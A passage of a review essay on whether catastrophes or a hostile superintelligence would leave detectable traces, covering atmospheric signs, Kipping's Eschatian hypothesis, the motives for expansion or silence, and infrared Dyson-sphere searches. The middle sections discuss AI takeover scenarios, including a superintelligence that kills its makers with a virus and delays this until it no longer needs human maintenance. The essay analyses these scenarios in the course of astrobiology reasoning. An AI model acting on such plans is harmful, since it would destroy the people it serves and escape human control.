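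Methane, which Stevens and colleagues considered the most promising gas to look for, looks like a poor sign of the death of humans alone. The Earth already emits about 600 billion kilograms of it a year, more than all human bodies weigh. People cause over half of those emissions, through farming, fossil fuels and waste, so a pandemic that killed only people would soon lower the level of methane in the air.

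### Runaway nanotechnology

If replicators consumed the biosphere but never left the planet, heat would at first be their most conspicuous product. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, calculated how fast such machines could work before they overheated their surroundings.

He estimated that the Earth's living matter has a mass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and that machines of current design would give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they build. Converting the biosphere would then release at most about 5 × 10²³ joules. The planet has to radiate this heat on top of what it receives from the Sun, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The machines would need about 20 months to convert the biosphere without warming the Earth by more than about 4 °C. If they finished in less than two weeks, the surface would reach the boiling point of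 water.

Freitas thought defenders on Earth would notice the heat in time. It would be much harder to notice from another star. In the 20-month case, the machines release about 10¹⁶ watts, which is about 500 times humanity's current use but only a forty-billionth of the Sun's output. In the two-week case, they release about a billionth of the Sun's output. The heat could also be spread over a longer time. McCluskey, replying to Freitas, pointed out that replicators could cut living things into pieces first and leave most of the decomposition for later, so the biosphere could die before giving off most of the heat.

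Freitas also considered solar-powered replicators. In his "gray dust" scenario, machines about half a micrometre across float in the air and build copies of themselves from its carbon dioxide. Ignoring the time they need to spread around the world, he calculated that they could black out the sky in two days and use up the carbon dioxide in another 72 days. In still air, dust of that size would take about 16 years to fall ten kilometres. A planet with a black sky and no carbon dioxide would look very odd to any astronomer who could examine its air.

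Stevens and colleagues focused on what the machines would leave behind. If replicators turned a quarter of the Earth's living matter into grains about a micrometre in size, the debris would hang in the air as dust or gather in dunes. Loose grains cast shadows on one another. When the light comes from directly behind the observer, the shadows disappear and the surface brightens, as the Moon does by about 40% near full moon. Stevens and colleagues suggested looking for a similar brightening just before a planet passes behind its star. But an Earth-like planet reflects so little of a Sun-like star's light that the brightening would change the combined light of the star and planet by less than one part in a billion.

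The grains would eventually wash into the sea and sink. Stevens and colleagues expected this to take several thousand years. But by their own assumptions, a quarter of Freitas's biomass is about 1.2 trillion tonnes, which would be gone in roughly 400 to 1,200 years at one to three billion tonnes a year. That is still much longer than the traces of a war or a plague would last.

### Pollution and wreckage

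Some of the longest-lasting traces come from industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, have no significant natural source. Some disappear from the air within decades, but Stevens and colleagues allowed for pollution that stays detectable for up to 100,000 years. They cited a 2014 calculation by Lin, Abad and Loeb that the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), then not yet launched, could detect CFCs at ten times the Earth's level.

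If astronomers found the long-lived gases without the short-lived ones, they could infer that production had stopped, but not that the producers were dead, since a civilization might have banned CFCs, as ours largely has. Still, the long-lived gases would remain after an otherwise silent catastrophe. If a pandemic killed everyone tomorrow, refrigerants would stay in the air for decades after the gases from decaying bodies had gone.

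A civilization might also dump nuclear waste into its star, though detecting the waste would again show only that somebody had run reactors. In 1980, Whitmire and Wright calculated that waste from plutonium and uranium-233 reactors would give the star an excess of praseodymium, a metal that is rare in the Sun. Sun-like stars have deep mixing layers that would probably dilute the praseodymium. Stars more than about one and a half times as massive as the Sun have thinner mixing layers, so the waste from using about half a percent of the Earth's uranium-238 could be detectable in them.

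Collisions between satellites could set off a chain reaction that fills the space around a planet with debris. The debris might settle into a ring and last for up to 100,000 years. Stevens and colleagues thought that telescopes of the time could not detect such a ring around an Earth-sized planet. A natural impact could also make one, and an artificial ring would not show whether its makers had survived.

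The most violent case Stevens and colleagues considered is the destruction of an entire planet. Pulling the Earth apart takes at least 10³² joules, about three days of the Sun's output. If all of that energy came out as a short flash of gamma rays, the flash would look as bright from about 130 light-years away as the 1998 burst did from Earth. But a natural collision between two planets releases similar energy, and the debris would be mostly ordinary rock. The researchers doubted that astronomers on Earth would recognize what had happened.

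### How many traces exist at once

Stevens and colleagues concluded that observers could already look for some of these signs, but that finding one would be difficult and might take luck. The chance of finding a sign depends on how long it lasts. They recommended the search largely because it is cheap, since astronomers collect the necessary data for other reasons.

Suppose that one civilization in the Galaxy destroys itself every 1,000 years and that the trace lasts 30 years. The average number of traces at any time is then 30/1,000, or 0.03, which means about a 3% chance that even one exists. Distance delays the light but doesn't change the result: an observer 10,000 light-years away also sees the trace for 30 years, only later. With the lifetimes that Stevens and colleagues gave, and the same rate for every kind of disaster, the numbers are:

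| Disaster | How long the trace lasts | Average number in the Galaxy at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0–5 years | At most 0.005 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1–30 years | 0.001–0.03 |
| Planet-bound nanotechnology | More than 1,000 years | More than 1 |
| Polluted air | 10–100,000 years | 0.01–100 |
| Debris in orbit | Less than 100,000 years | Less than 100 |
| Destroyed planet | Less than 100,000 years | Less than 100 |
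| Polluted star | More than 100,000 years | More than 100 |

These numbers are for the whole Galaxy, but astronomers can study the air of small planets only around nearby stars. About 2,000 of the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars lie within 50 light-years. If the 30-year traces are spread evenly among the stars, the chance that there is one within 50 light-years is less than one in a billion. For a 50% chance, more than a million civilizations would have to destroy themselves in the Galaxy every year. At that rate, more civilizations would destroy themselves in about 100,000 years than there are stars in the Galaxy.

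Whether one of these catastrophes is silent therefore depends on when astronomers look, as well as on their distance and instruments. Suppose astronomers ten light-years away measured the Earth's air before a nuclear war and again two years after it, with a telescope that could separate the planet's light from the Sun's. They might well see that something terrible had happened. With a weaker telescope, or from the other side of the Galaxy, they would see nothing. If they looked fifty years after the war, they would probably find clear air and no sign of what had happened.

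### What telescopes can measure now

Astronomers usually study a planet's air while the planet passes in front of its star. Gases in the air absorb starlight at particular wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more light at those wavelengths. When the planet passes behind the star, the drop in infrared brightness shows how much heat its day side gives off. According to *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026), the only temperate rocky planets that current telescopes can study in these ways orbit red dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler than the Sun.

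One of the most promising is TRAPPIST-1 e, a planet slightly smaller than Earth and about 39 light-years away. *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) presented JWST spectra from four of its passages in front of its star. They contain hints of methane, the gas that Stevens and colleagues recommended for detecting a pandemic. But the star is cool enough to have gas molecules in its own atmosphere, so the signal may come from the star. In SciTechDaily's *Webb Detects a Possible Ingredient of Life on Distant Exoplanet*, Sukrit Ranjan, one of the researchers, says the first question is still whether the planet has an atmosphere.

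Dark spots and bright patches on the star cause much of the trouble, because they add their own features to the spectrum. *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026) describes a way to correct for this, using TRAPPIST-1 b, a neighbouring planet that appears to have no air, to measure the star's contribution and then comparing the result with four passages of TRAPPIST-1 c. The comparison showed no carbon dioxide, water or methane, but it could not rule out a methane signal that changed the amount of blocked starlight by a few tens of parts per million. More observing time may not solve the problem. *Veiled in Starlight* (2026) simulated as many as 100 passages of TRAPPIST-1 f with each of two JWST instruments, and still concluded that astronomers need better ways to remove the star's contribution.

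The spots on TRAPPIST-1 change from one observation to the next, so a planet's measured spectrum can change even if the planet stays the same. This is a particular problem for recognizing a nuclear war by comparing a planet's air before and after.

For some planets, astronomers can at least say which atmospheres are unlikely. TRAPPIST-1 d probably doesn't have clear air like Earth's, according to *Biosignature detectability on transiting habitable worlds with ELT/ANDES* (2026), but it could have thin air like Mars's, high clouds like Venus's, or no air. In July 2026, *Astronomers discover 1st atmosphere around a rocky Earth-like planet* (Gohd, 2026) reported the first detection of an atmosphere on a rocky planet at a distance from its star where water could be liquid. The planet is LHS 1140 b, and the gas is helium, according to *This “exotic weirdo” exoplanet has a rocky surface and an atmosphere*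 (Grossman, 2026). Detecting helium would not show whether a planet had ever had a war, a plague or a factory.

Hot planets are easier to study. The day side of TOI-561 b, a world probably covered in molten rock, should be close to 2,700 °C if the planet has no air. SciTechDaily's *Webb Telescope Spots “Impossible” Atmosphere Around Ancient Super-Earth* reports a measurement nearly 1,000 degrees lower, which suggests that an atmosphere carries heat to the night side. Astronomers have also begun to identify the surface of LHS 3844 b, a hot planet with no air. *James Webb Space Telescope directly studies an exoplanet's surface* reports that the planet's heat looks like that of dark volcanic rock, not an Earth-like crust. Astronomers plan further observations to find out whether the surface is solid rock or loose grains. Until they can make that distinction on a bare planet at 725 °C, they have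 little hope of finding microscopic machine debris on a cool planet with weather.

### The Eschatian hypothesis

*The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping 2025) proposes that the first civilization we detect is likely to be unusually loud and may be close to its end, even though the estimates above make a dying civilization seem a poor search target. (The name comes from the Greek word for "last".) The argument starts from the fact that astronomers often find extreme examples first. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbited a pulsar, the collapsed remnant of a star, but only eight of the 6,052 such planets known by December 2025 orbit pulsars. Giants late in their lives make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye, but fewer than one in a hundred of all stars.

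Kipping tested the idea with a simple model. Quiet civilizations have a constant brightness L₋, and loud ones reach a higher brightness L₊ for part of their lives. A source that is 100 times brighter is visible 10 times as far away, and therefore throughout 1,000 times the volume. In general, the volume grows as brightness to the power 3/2. If η is the small share of all civilizations' time that is spent in the loud state, the ratio of loud to quiet detections is

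N₊/N₋ ≈ η(L₊/L₋)^(3/2)

If civilizations are loud for a millionth of the time, they must be at least 10,000 times brighter than usual during that time to dominate the detections. A civilization that lasts 10,000 years would be loud for about four days, and would have to release at least 1% of its lifetime's energy in those days.

That figure assumes that every civilization has such an outburst. By Kipping's formula, the outburst must use nearly 5% of a civilization's lifetime energy if only one in ten has one, and all of it if only one in a thousand does. The power of 3/2 also assumes that civilizations are spread evenly in every direction. The Milky Way is a disc about a thousand light-years thick, so for sources visible from much farther than that, the number within range grows only in proportion to brightness. Loud civilizations might then have to be up to a million times brighter, rather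 than 10,000 times.

Kipping remarked that a global nuclear war would be the brightest display humanity could produce, and noted that someone at a 1971 meeting had suggested setting off the world's arsenal as a signal to aliens. But the arsenal's energy would fall far short of his condition. It equals about two weeks of humanity's current energy use, whereas 1% of 10,000 years of use is a century's worth. To satisfy the formula with so little energy, all the weapons would have to release it within about 20 millionths of a second.

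In gamma rays alone the contrast would be much greater, because civilizations normally emit hardly any. But the model only compares loud civilizations with quiet ones, and doesn't show that either can be detected. A nuclear war could be by far a civilization's brightest gamma-ray event and still be invisible from the nearest star. The hypothesis is more plausible for civilizations with much more power than ours, which may also be much older. *SETI in 2020* (2021) recounts a 2020 argument by Kipping and colleagues that first contact will be with a species that has had technology for far longer than us. Both ideas can be right, since an old civilization can also be near its end.

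A doomed civilization might also signal on purpose. In a video quoted in Felton's *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025), Kipping imagined one sending messages as a last resort, because it would no longer have a reason to fear being found. Scharf had also suggested a distress signal, but he considered the sadder possibility that civilizations collapse before they can do anything that would attract attention.

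Even if both are bright enough to see, an outburst of this kind is much easier to miss than an expansion. An expansion keeps growing, so one infrared picture could reveal one that started a million years ago. An outburst is over in days and leaves at most the faint traces described by Stevens and colleagues. If one happens somewhere in the Galaxy every 1,000 years, a survey that watched the whole Galaxy continuously for ten years would have about a 1% chance of catching one. Kipping therefore recommended surveys that photograph large parts of the sky repeatedly, such as the one at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, and advised astronomers to look for any short-lived event that they can't explain by natural causes.

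## Arguments about motive: could a hostile superintelligence stay silent?

A superintelligence that had killed its makers would have the means to expand but might not have a motive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed the standard argument that it would expand. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so machines built for very different purposes would have the same reason to collect them.

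Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković applied this argument to civilizations in general in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). If a civilization values happiness, more resources can support more happy minds, and if it values knowledge, those resources can run more computers. The reasoning applies equally to goals that are worthless to us, such as making paperclips, because a machine with that goal could make more of them with two stars than with one.

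Safety is another reason to expand, because a machine that stays in one place could lose everything in one disaster. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, backups around other stars are worth having if pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything at home, V is the value of carrying on, and c is the energy the backups require. That energy could be tiny. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which humanity uses in about two seconds. But the inequality leaves out the risk that distant copies change and become rivals.

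A machine that wants as much as possible of something would be easier to see than one that only wants to be safe. The first has a reason to use the whole output of every star it reaches, while the second needs copies of itself in many places, and these can be small.

### Modest or impatient goals

Some goals have an upper limit. A machine might need to make only a million paperclips, or it might seize control of the signal that measures its success, set it to the maximum and have nothing more to gain. Sandberg and colleagues thought that civilizations with limited aims might be common and stay at home. They didn't think this could explain the empty sky, because more ambitious civilizations would still be visible. They also considered staying at home risky, since another civilization might expand.

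The usual reply is that a limited goal doesn't limit the effort a machine spends making sure it has achieved that goal. Suppose a machine is 99.99% certain that it has succeeded. More resources can raise that certainty by at most 0.01 percentage points, but if the machine has no other use for them, it may as well take them. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a single mathematical problem.

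This reply seems strong to me only if expansion itself is safe. If sending out probes carried more than a one in ten thousand chance of provoking a stronger neighbour or creating a rival, the same machine would do better not to send any. It might still use all the light of its own star, which would be easy to see from nearby but easy to miss from another galaxy.

An impatient machine might not care about distant stars either. If it valued everything 1% less for each year of delay, a gain 10,000 years away would be worth less than 1/10⁴³ of the same gain today, and there are too few galaxies within reach to make up for that. Sandberg and colleagues expected patient civilizations to carry out the largest projects, since impatient ones would never start them.

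But impatience of this kind wouldn't necessarily prevent expansion. At half the speed of light, the nearest star is less than nine years away, so the delay would reduce the star's value to the machine by only about 8%. Once a copy of the machine had settled there, it could make the same calculation about the next star. Impatience would keep a machine at home only if it were much stronger than this, or if the machine cared only about what happened there.

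### Disasters before expansion

AI could also cause a catastrophe before anything could leave the planet. The astronomer Garrett (2024) proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that this happens to almost all technical civilizations. AI can improve quickly because it mostly depends on computation, whereas settling other planets requires energy, materials and ways to survive in space. He therefore expected superintelligence within decades and self-sufficient settlements only after many decades or even centuries.

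Garrett described two ways a civilization could end in the meantime. Rival groups might build AI into their weapons, and decisions made at machine speed might escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed both people and machines. Or a superintelligence might come to see its makers as a nuisance that used too much energy and space, and release a lethal virus.

He estimated that technical civilizations last 100 to 200 years. To compare this with the results of radio searches, he used the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions (such as the share of suitable planets where life develops) and by a civilization's lifetime. With optimistic values for the fractions, it becomes

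N ≈ 0.01 L_c

where N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that are using radio and L_c is how many years each one does so. (Garrett writes L for this lifetime.) For lifetimes of 100 to 200 years, N is one or two, and radio telescopes could easily have missed them.

The superintelligence would survive the virus, which weakens the virus as an explanation for the silence. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected that biological civilizations may be short-lived, but machines that replaced them should become visible to us. Garrett's own paper supports this objection, since he found it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers and considered machine civilizations especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy.

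For the virus to lead to silence, the machine would have to break down after killing its makers. That is possible, because releasing a virus is far easier than running mines, power stations and chip factories without people. But a machine that could plan ahead would have a good reason not to release the virus until it no longer needed human maintenance. A breakdown therefore seems more likely after an accident, or after people had used the machine as a weapon. A comment on the forum post *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* suggests that advanced AIs might instead destroy themselves and their surroundings through conflicts or technological accidents. This would have to happen before any of them had settled far away.

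Garrett's numbers also fit an empty sky only if virtually every civilization failed to produce machines that spread from star to star. If N is 0.01 times the lifetime, a new technical civilization appears in the Galaxy every century, which makes about 50 million in the last five billion years. If even one in a million had produced such machines, there would have been about 50 expansions in our Galaxy. Garrett noted that biologists prefer much smaller values for the fractions. With those values, the Galaxy might be empty even if AI never destroyed a civilization.

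A year later Garrett offered a different explanation. In Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, civilizations may survive for a very long time but use technologies that we can recognize only briefly. If technology grows exponentially at rate α, the time it spends in the detectable range is

τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min)

where K_min is the level at which others can first detect it and K_max is the level at which it passes beyond their instruments. Garrett assumed a millionfold difference between the two. If technology doubles every five years, the window is then about 100 years. If it doubles every year, as it might under a superintelligence, the window is about 20.

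That could explain why we don't hear alien radio, but a machine that runs on starlight must shed heat however advanced it is. Garrett accepted this and expected structures such as Dyson spheres to remain detectable for millions of years. He recommended searching for them because their visibility depends so little on their builders' technology.

### Quiet expansion

A superintelligence could also spread without changing the stars it reached. In the scenario of *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, small probes stay dormant for long periods, use little local material and seldom communicate. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of roughly 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe then led to two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

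A superintelligence might prefer to stay silent for several reasons. Engineering visible from far away could reveal it to a stronger rival, and it might be cautious even without knowing that such a rival existed. A thin network of small sites might be easier to keep loyal than thousands of powerful colonies. It might also want to watch young civilizations without disturbing them. If several superintelligences met, they might agree to stay inconspicuous and join forces against any that didn't.

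Hanson's argument about competition, though, implies that loud expanders should outgrow quiet ones. The size of that advantage is unclear. Probes already travelling close to the speed of light can't go much faster, and a machine trying to expand quickly might send scouts ahead before building anything large. A loud expander would also be easier for its enemies to find.

A quiet network would have to control its own members, too. With a billion sites, even a one in a billion chance of each site turning loud would produce one loud site on average, and its descendants could then spread. The proposal would limit how often probes copy themselves and let the original civilization shut them down. But from 10,000 light-years away, news of a rebellion would take 10,000 years to reach home, and the order to stop it would take just as long to come back. Guards at every site could respond faster, but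 they would also have to stay loyal.

As its main explanation for the empty sky, the paper proposes that no old civilization with self-sustaining machine industry arose close enough to reach us, rather than that everyone is hiding. Quiet probes would take so few resources that some civilization should have sent them, and over billions of years some should have reached the Solar System. A small dormant probe could escape notice here, but hiding could explain the empty sky only if every old civilization were equally discreet.

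A machine might also leave its makers alive and forbid them to expand into space. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* considers three ways in which AI could keep a civilization small: killing everyone, persuading everyone, or using force. It favours force, because persuasion would have to work on everybody forever, and a machine that killed everyone would need a separate reason to limit its own growth. The second objection is a good one, since hostility towards its makers doesn't give a machine any reason not to expand. If permanent restrictions destroyed most of a civilization's potential, they would be a silent catastrophe even though its members survived.

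### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggested that advanced civilizations may already have expanded and are now *aestivating*, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. They would be waiting for the universe to cool, because the same amount of energy would then allow more computing. A machine that wanted to do as much computing as possible might sleep for the same reason.

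The argument depends on the cost of erasing information. According to a result known as Landauer's principle, a computer that gets rid of one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T must give up at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by running calculations in a reversible way, but they still have to correct errors, and that means erasing bits. The radiation left over from the Big Bang now has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero. After roughly a trillion years, the temperature of empty space will settle near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy at that time, would support more computation than the whole observable universe could support now.

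A civilization that accepted this reasoning would seize as much territory as it wanted, leave machines to guard it, and wait. It could let its stars shine, since a star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime. That loss is small if the civilization can later convert the rest of the mass into energy. If it can't, starlight is a large part of the energy it could get from the star, and collecting that light would be very visible.

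Sandberg and colleagues also considered how such a civilization might protect its property from galaxy collisions, which can fling stars, gas and dark matter into intergalactic space. Moving a large galaxy out of the way over a billion years would release about 2 × 10⁴¹ watts, or 20,000 times the light of all the stars in the Milky Way. A civilization that valued dark matter as a source of energy might think this worth doing. Sandberg and colleagues took the absence of such engineering as evidence against sleepers that value dark matter. Sleepers that cared only about ordinary matter would have little reason to do anything so visible.

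The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, together with Hanson, disputed the central claim in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They explained that a computer uses up order, or *negentropy*, when it erases a bit, and that one bit's worth of order removes one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had in effect assumed that the resulting disorder could go only into the background radiation, where a lower temperature helps, but today's universe contains many other places to put it.

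For example, a civilization could run an engine on the heat flowing between two bodies at different temperatures. The engine could power the erasing of bits, with the disorder going into the cooler body, until the temperatures were equal. This process does not involve the background radiation, so the civilization loses nothing by doing it now. Bennett and colleagues concluded that waiting offers no benefit until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it.

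Before that point, they suggested, a civilization that had used up the differences within its own territory could take more matter and build an insulated container from it. It could then trap some background radiation inside and use the container as a new cold body. It could repeat this until no unclaimed matter was left within reach. A cooling universe would therefore give it another reason to control as much matter as possible.

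Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that their model treats the background radiation as an endless heat bath that gets colder, and leaves out how the radiation thins as space expands. They said a more realistic treatment might undermine both the original argument and their reply. Still, the case for waiting was supposed to follow from simple thermodynamics, and I think they showed that it doesn't.

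They didn't show that an active civilization must be bright. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that slower computers need less negentropy per operation, so aliens might want to run slowly, though they should still start as soon as they can. A machine with plenty of time could therefore compute at low power. But Hanson also expected it to stay active enough to watch for and respond to attackers.

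### How rare loud takeovers must be

So there are ways for a hostile superintelligence to stay silent. To explain an empty sky, however, almost every one of them might have to. Let M be the number of takeovers that have begun within our past light cone, counting only those in which the superintelligence outlived its makers' rule and kept working. Let L be the share of takeovers that are loud. If the loud ones expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, the expected number we could see is

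M × L × (1 − v³)

where the last factor removes those that would have reached us already. An AI-assisted war or plague that leaves no working superintelligence makes M smaller and doesn't affect L.

Suppose loud expansions are slow and M is one million, which is only one takeover for every 10¹⁶ stars in the observable universe. If half of all takeovers are loud, we should expect to see about 500,000. If L is one in a million, we should expect to see one, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%. If L is three in a million, that chance falls to 5%.

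The table shows how large L can be before we should expect to see more than one:

| Number of takeovers, M | Limit on L, slow expansion | Limit on L, 99% of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 34 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 34 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | No limit |
| 1 or fewer | No limit | No limit |

If the survey missed nine out of ten loud takeovers, L could be ten times as large, but it would still have to be tiny if M were one million.

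Fast expansion helps less than the last column suggests. With a million takeovers, 33 of the 34 loud ones would already have had time to reach us. The forum post *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* goes further and imagines a hostile AI that expands faster than light and fills the universe before anyone can see it. Known physics gives no reason to expect that, and the post calls the idea very speculative.

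L could conceivably be as low as one in a million, or even zero if every superintelligence faced the same decisive reason to stay dark. The dispute over aestivation matters because the argument for it rests on the laws of thermodynamics, which are the same in every galaxy, whereas fear, impatience and limited goals could vary from one machine to the next. But even a sound argument for waiting would persuade only machines that wanted computation and were willing to wait for it. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that one unusual civilization, or one group within it, could spoil an explanation based on shared behaviour.

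They answered that the first civilization in a region could restrain later ones. Machines guarding its territory might stop anyone else from launching self-copying probes, and to people living inside the region it would look as if every civilization had chosen not to launch them.

Enforcement would reduce the number of independent decisions, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose each silent ruler controlled a sphere a billion light-years in radius. A sphere ten billion light-years in radius has the volume of about a thousand of these. The first thousand takeovers would then matter more than the full million, and L among those thousand would have to be about one in a thousand. Even this overstates the rulers' control, because each would need at least a billion years to reach the edge of its territory, and others could start expanding in the meantime.

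We don't need arguments about motive to explain an empty sky if M is small. If only one takeover has begun within our past light cone, we should expect to see at most one, however loud hostile superintelligences are. If the average number is 0.1, the chance that we see none is at least 90%. M could be that low because life or intelligence is extremely rare, because civilizations usually destroy themselves before they build a superintelligence, or because most of them keep control of the ones they build. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* treats humanity being first as a narrow possibility, and therefore looks for something that stops civilizations from expanding. But if no other civilization within our past light cone has reached that stage, there was no expansion to stop, and we can learn almost nothing from an empty sky about what a hostile superintelligence would want.

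## Observation: what searches of the sky have found

Astronomers have searched for large-scale energy use in other galaxies and around individual stars in our own, but have confirmed no cases. They could have missed a civilization or its successor, depending on how much starlight it uses, how warm its machinery is and how far away it is.

### How to recognize waste heat

A galaxy full of collectors looks too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared, by matching amounts, because the starlight they absorb leaves as waste heat. If x is the share of starlight that the collectors absorb, and the machines have no other source of power, the light that leaves the stars and their collectors is

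(1 − x) × ordinary starlight + x × heat from the machines

where the second term carries the same total energy as the starlight it replaces. The heat from machinery at −173 °C is strongest at about thirty micrometres, three times the wavelength for room temperature.

Dust between the stars also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. Hot dust around a black hole that is swallowing gas at the center of a galaxy glows in the infrared too. An infrared excess alone therefore proves little, but there are ways to check its source. Dust reddens the light of glowing hydrogen, whereas a swarm of collectors around the stars would not. Dust also leaves bumps and dips in the infrared spectrum, while the spectrum of heat from machinery should be smooth. Collectors block starlight without removing stars, so a galaxy with many of them would seem too heavy for its brightness.

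### Whole galaxies

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this exchange in the light of 129 nearby galaxies, from the far ultraviolet to the infrared. They fitted two models to each galaxy's measurements, which covered up to 24 wavelength bands. One model contained stars, gas, dust and a central black hole, and the other added a swarm of collectors. Because the second model has two more adjustable numbers, it had to fit much better to count as a detection. It did not fit that much better for any of the galaxies.

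To test what they could have detected, they added simulated waste heat to the measurements, in steps up to 50% of the starlight. In elliptical galaxies, which are mostly old and contain little dust, they detected half of the simulated swarms once the swarms used 4–5% of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, where new stars heat plenty of dust, the swarms had to use about 20% for half to be detected.

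If a fraction f of galaxies had swarms, and the method could detect a swarm in N of the galaxies examined, the chance of finding none would be (1 − f)^N. For swarms that use a quarter of a galaxy's starlight, N is 112, and this chance exceeds 5% only if f is below 2.6%. For swarms that use 5% of the starlight, N is only 19 and the limit on f rises to 14.6%. The search is sensitive, but the sample is so small that one galaxy in forty could still have a swarm that uses a quarter of its starlight.

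Galaxies with bright, dusty centers are still hard to interpret. In M77, a nearby spiral whose central black hole heats a lot of dust, the larger model fit best with a swarm absorbing 18% of the starlight, but the fit wasn't significantly better than without a swarm. When Curtis and colleagues left out the center, the estimate fell to 10% and was consistent with zero, given its uncertainty. A civilization spread through the galaxy should have left excess infrared light wherever there are stars, including outside the center.

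Earlier searches could detect only a much larger effect. In 1999, Annis set the first limit by looking for galaxies whose brightness didn't match well-established relations with their other properties. In 2015, Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and other extended sources in data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. They found some oddities, including red spirals with little star formation, but ordinary dusty galaxies limited what they could rule out. According to Curtis and colleagues, both searches were sensitive only to civilizations that used at least 50–80% of a galaxy's starlight. The 2015 search is still more informative than the 2026 one about takeovers that used nearly all of a galaxy's starlight, because it covered almost 800 times as many objects.

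Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, tried to combine a large sample with a low threshold. They treated all the infrared light from each of 19,617 galaxies as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat. For room-temperature machinery, the typical limit is 540 million times the Sun's output, or 1.8% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

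They also concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat. That doesn't follow from their method, because they counted only galaxies whose upper limits on waste heat were below this threshold. A galaxy that really produced that much heat would have a limit above the threshold, so it could not have been counted. About 5% of the sample, or some 980 galaxies, have limits above the threshold. Dust probably explains nearly all of these, but the infrared measurements alone cannot rule out waste heat.

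The data from Huang and colleagues are more informative about complete use of a galaxy's starlight. Only eight of the 19,617 galaxies have upper limits on waste heat as high as the Milky Way's entire starlight. However, the team first removed galaxies with the colors of starbursts or active black holes. They acknowledged that a galaxy full of waste heat would have similar colors, so they may have discarded a real example.

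All of these infrared searches look for fairly warm machinery. The limits from Curtis and colleagues apply only above about −173 °C, because colder machines would glow mostly at wavelengths they didn't measure. A computer designed to erase bits with as little energy as possible might well run colder than that. In 2016, Lacki considered the extreme case of a galaxy completely enclosed by a screen only slightly warmer than the radiation left over from the Big Bang. He found no such object in a catalogue from the Planck satellite, which mapped the sky in microwaves. The search covered about three million galaxies and reached Milky Way-like ones about 2.3 billion light-years away.

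Lacki concluded that civilizations on this scale effectively don't exist in the observable universe. That goes well beyond the evidence, which excludes only complete, very cold enclosures in the galaxies within reach. In 2019 he pointed out that a civilization needn't enclose every star. Small stars far outnumber bright ones and last far longer, so they make a better long-term power supply, but they contribute little of a galaxy's light. A superintelligence could settle around most of a galaxy's stars and still use too little of the light for these searches to detect it.

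### Individual stars

If a takeover in another galaxy stopped at one star, we could not see it. Curtis and colleagues imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, using their method to observe us. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. The astronomer could be confident of a detection only if humanity had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 15 to 30 light-years of the Sun.

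Inside the Milky Way, astronomers can examine stars one at a time. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) combined WISE data with measurements from Gaia, a European satellite that charts the positions and brightness of stars. It set limits on how common Dyson spheres could be out to about 16,000 light-years. These limits were weak except for nearly complete spheres, mainly because young stars wrapped in dust look much like Dyson spheres.

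In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven candidates. All were red dwarfs that looked normal in visible light but seemed to give off 7–17% of their energy as infrared. The sample was drawn from stars detected by Gaia in visible light, so it would have missed any star that was completely enclosed.

At the relevant wavelengths, WISE blurs together objects up to 6 or 12 arcseconds apart. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) explains that a dusty galaxy behind a red dwarf can therefore look like a cold Dyson sphere. Ren and colleagues found evidence for this in 2024 and 2025, when they detected radio waves from close to several of the candidates. Only about one red dwarf in 200 is a detectable, persistent radio source, so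 a black hole in a background galaxy was a much more likely explanation.

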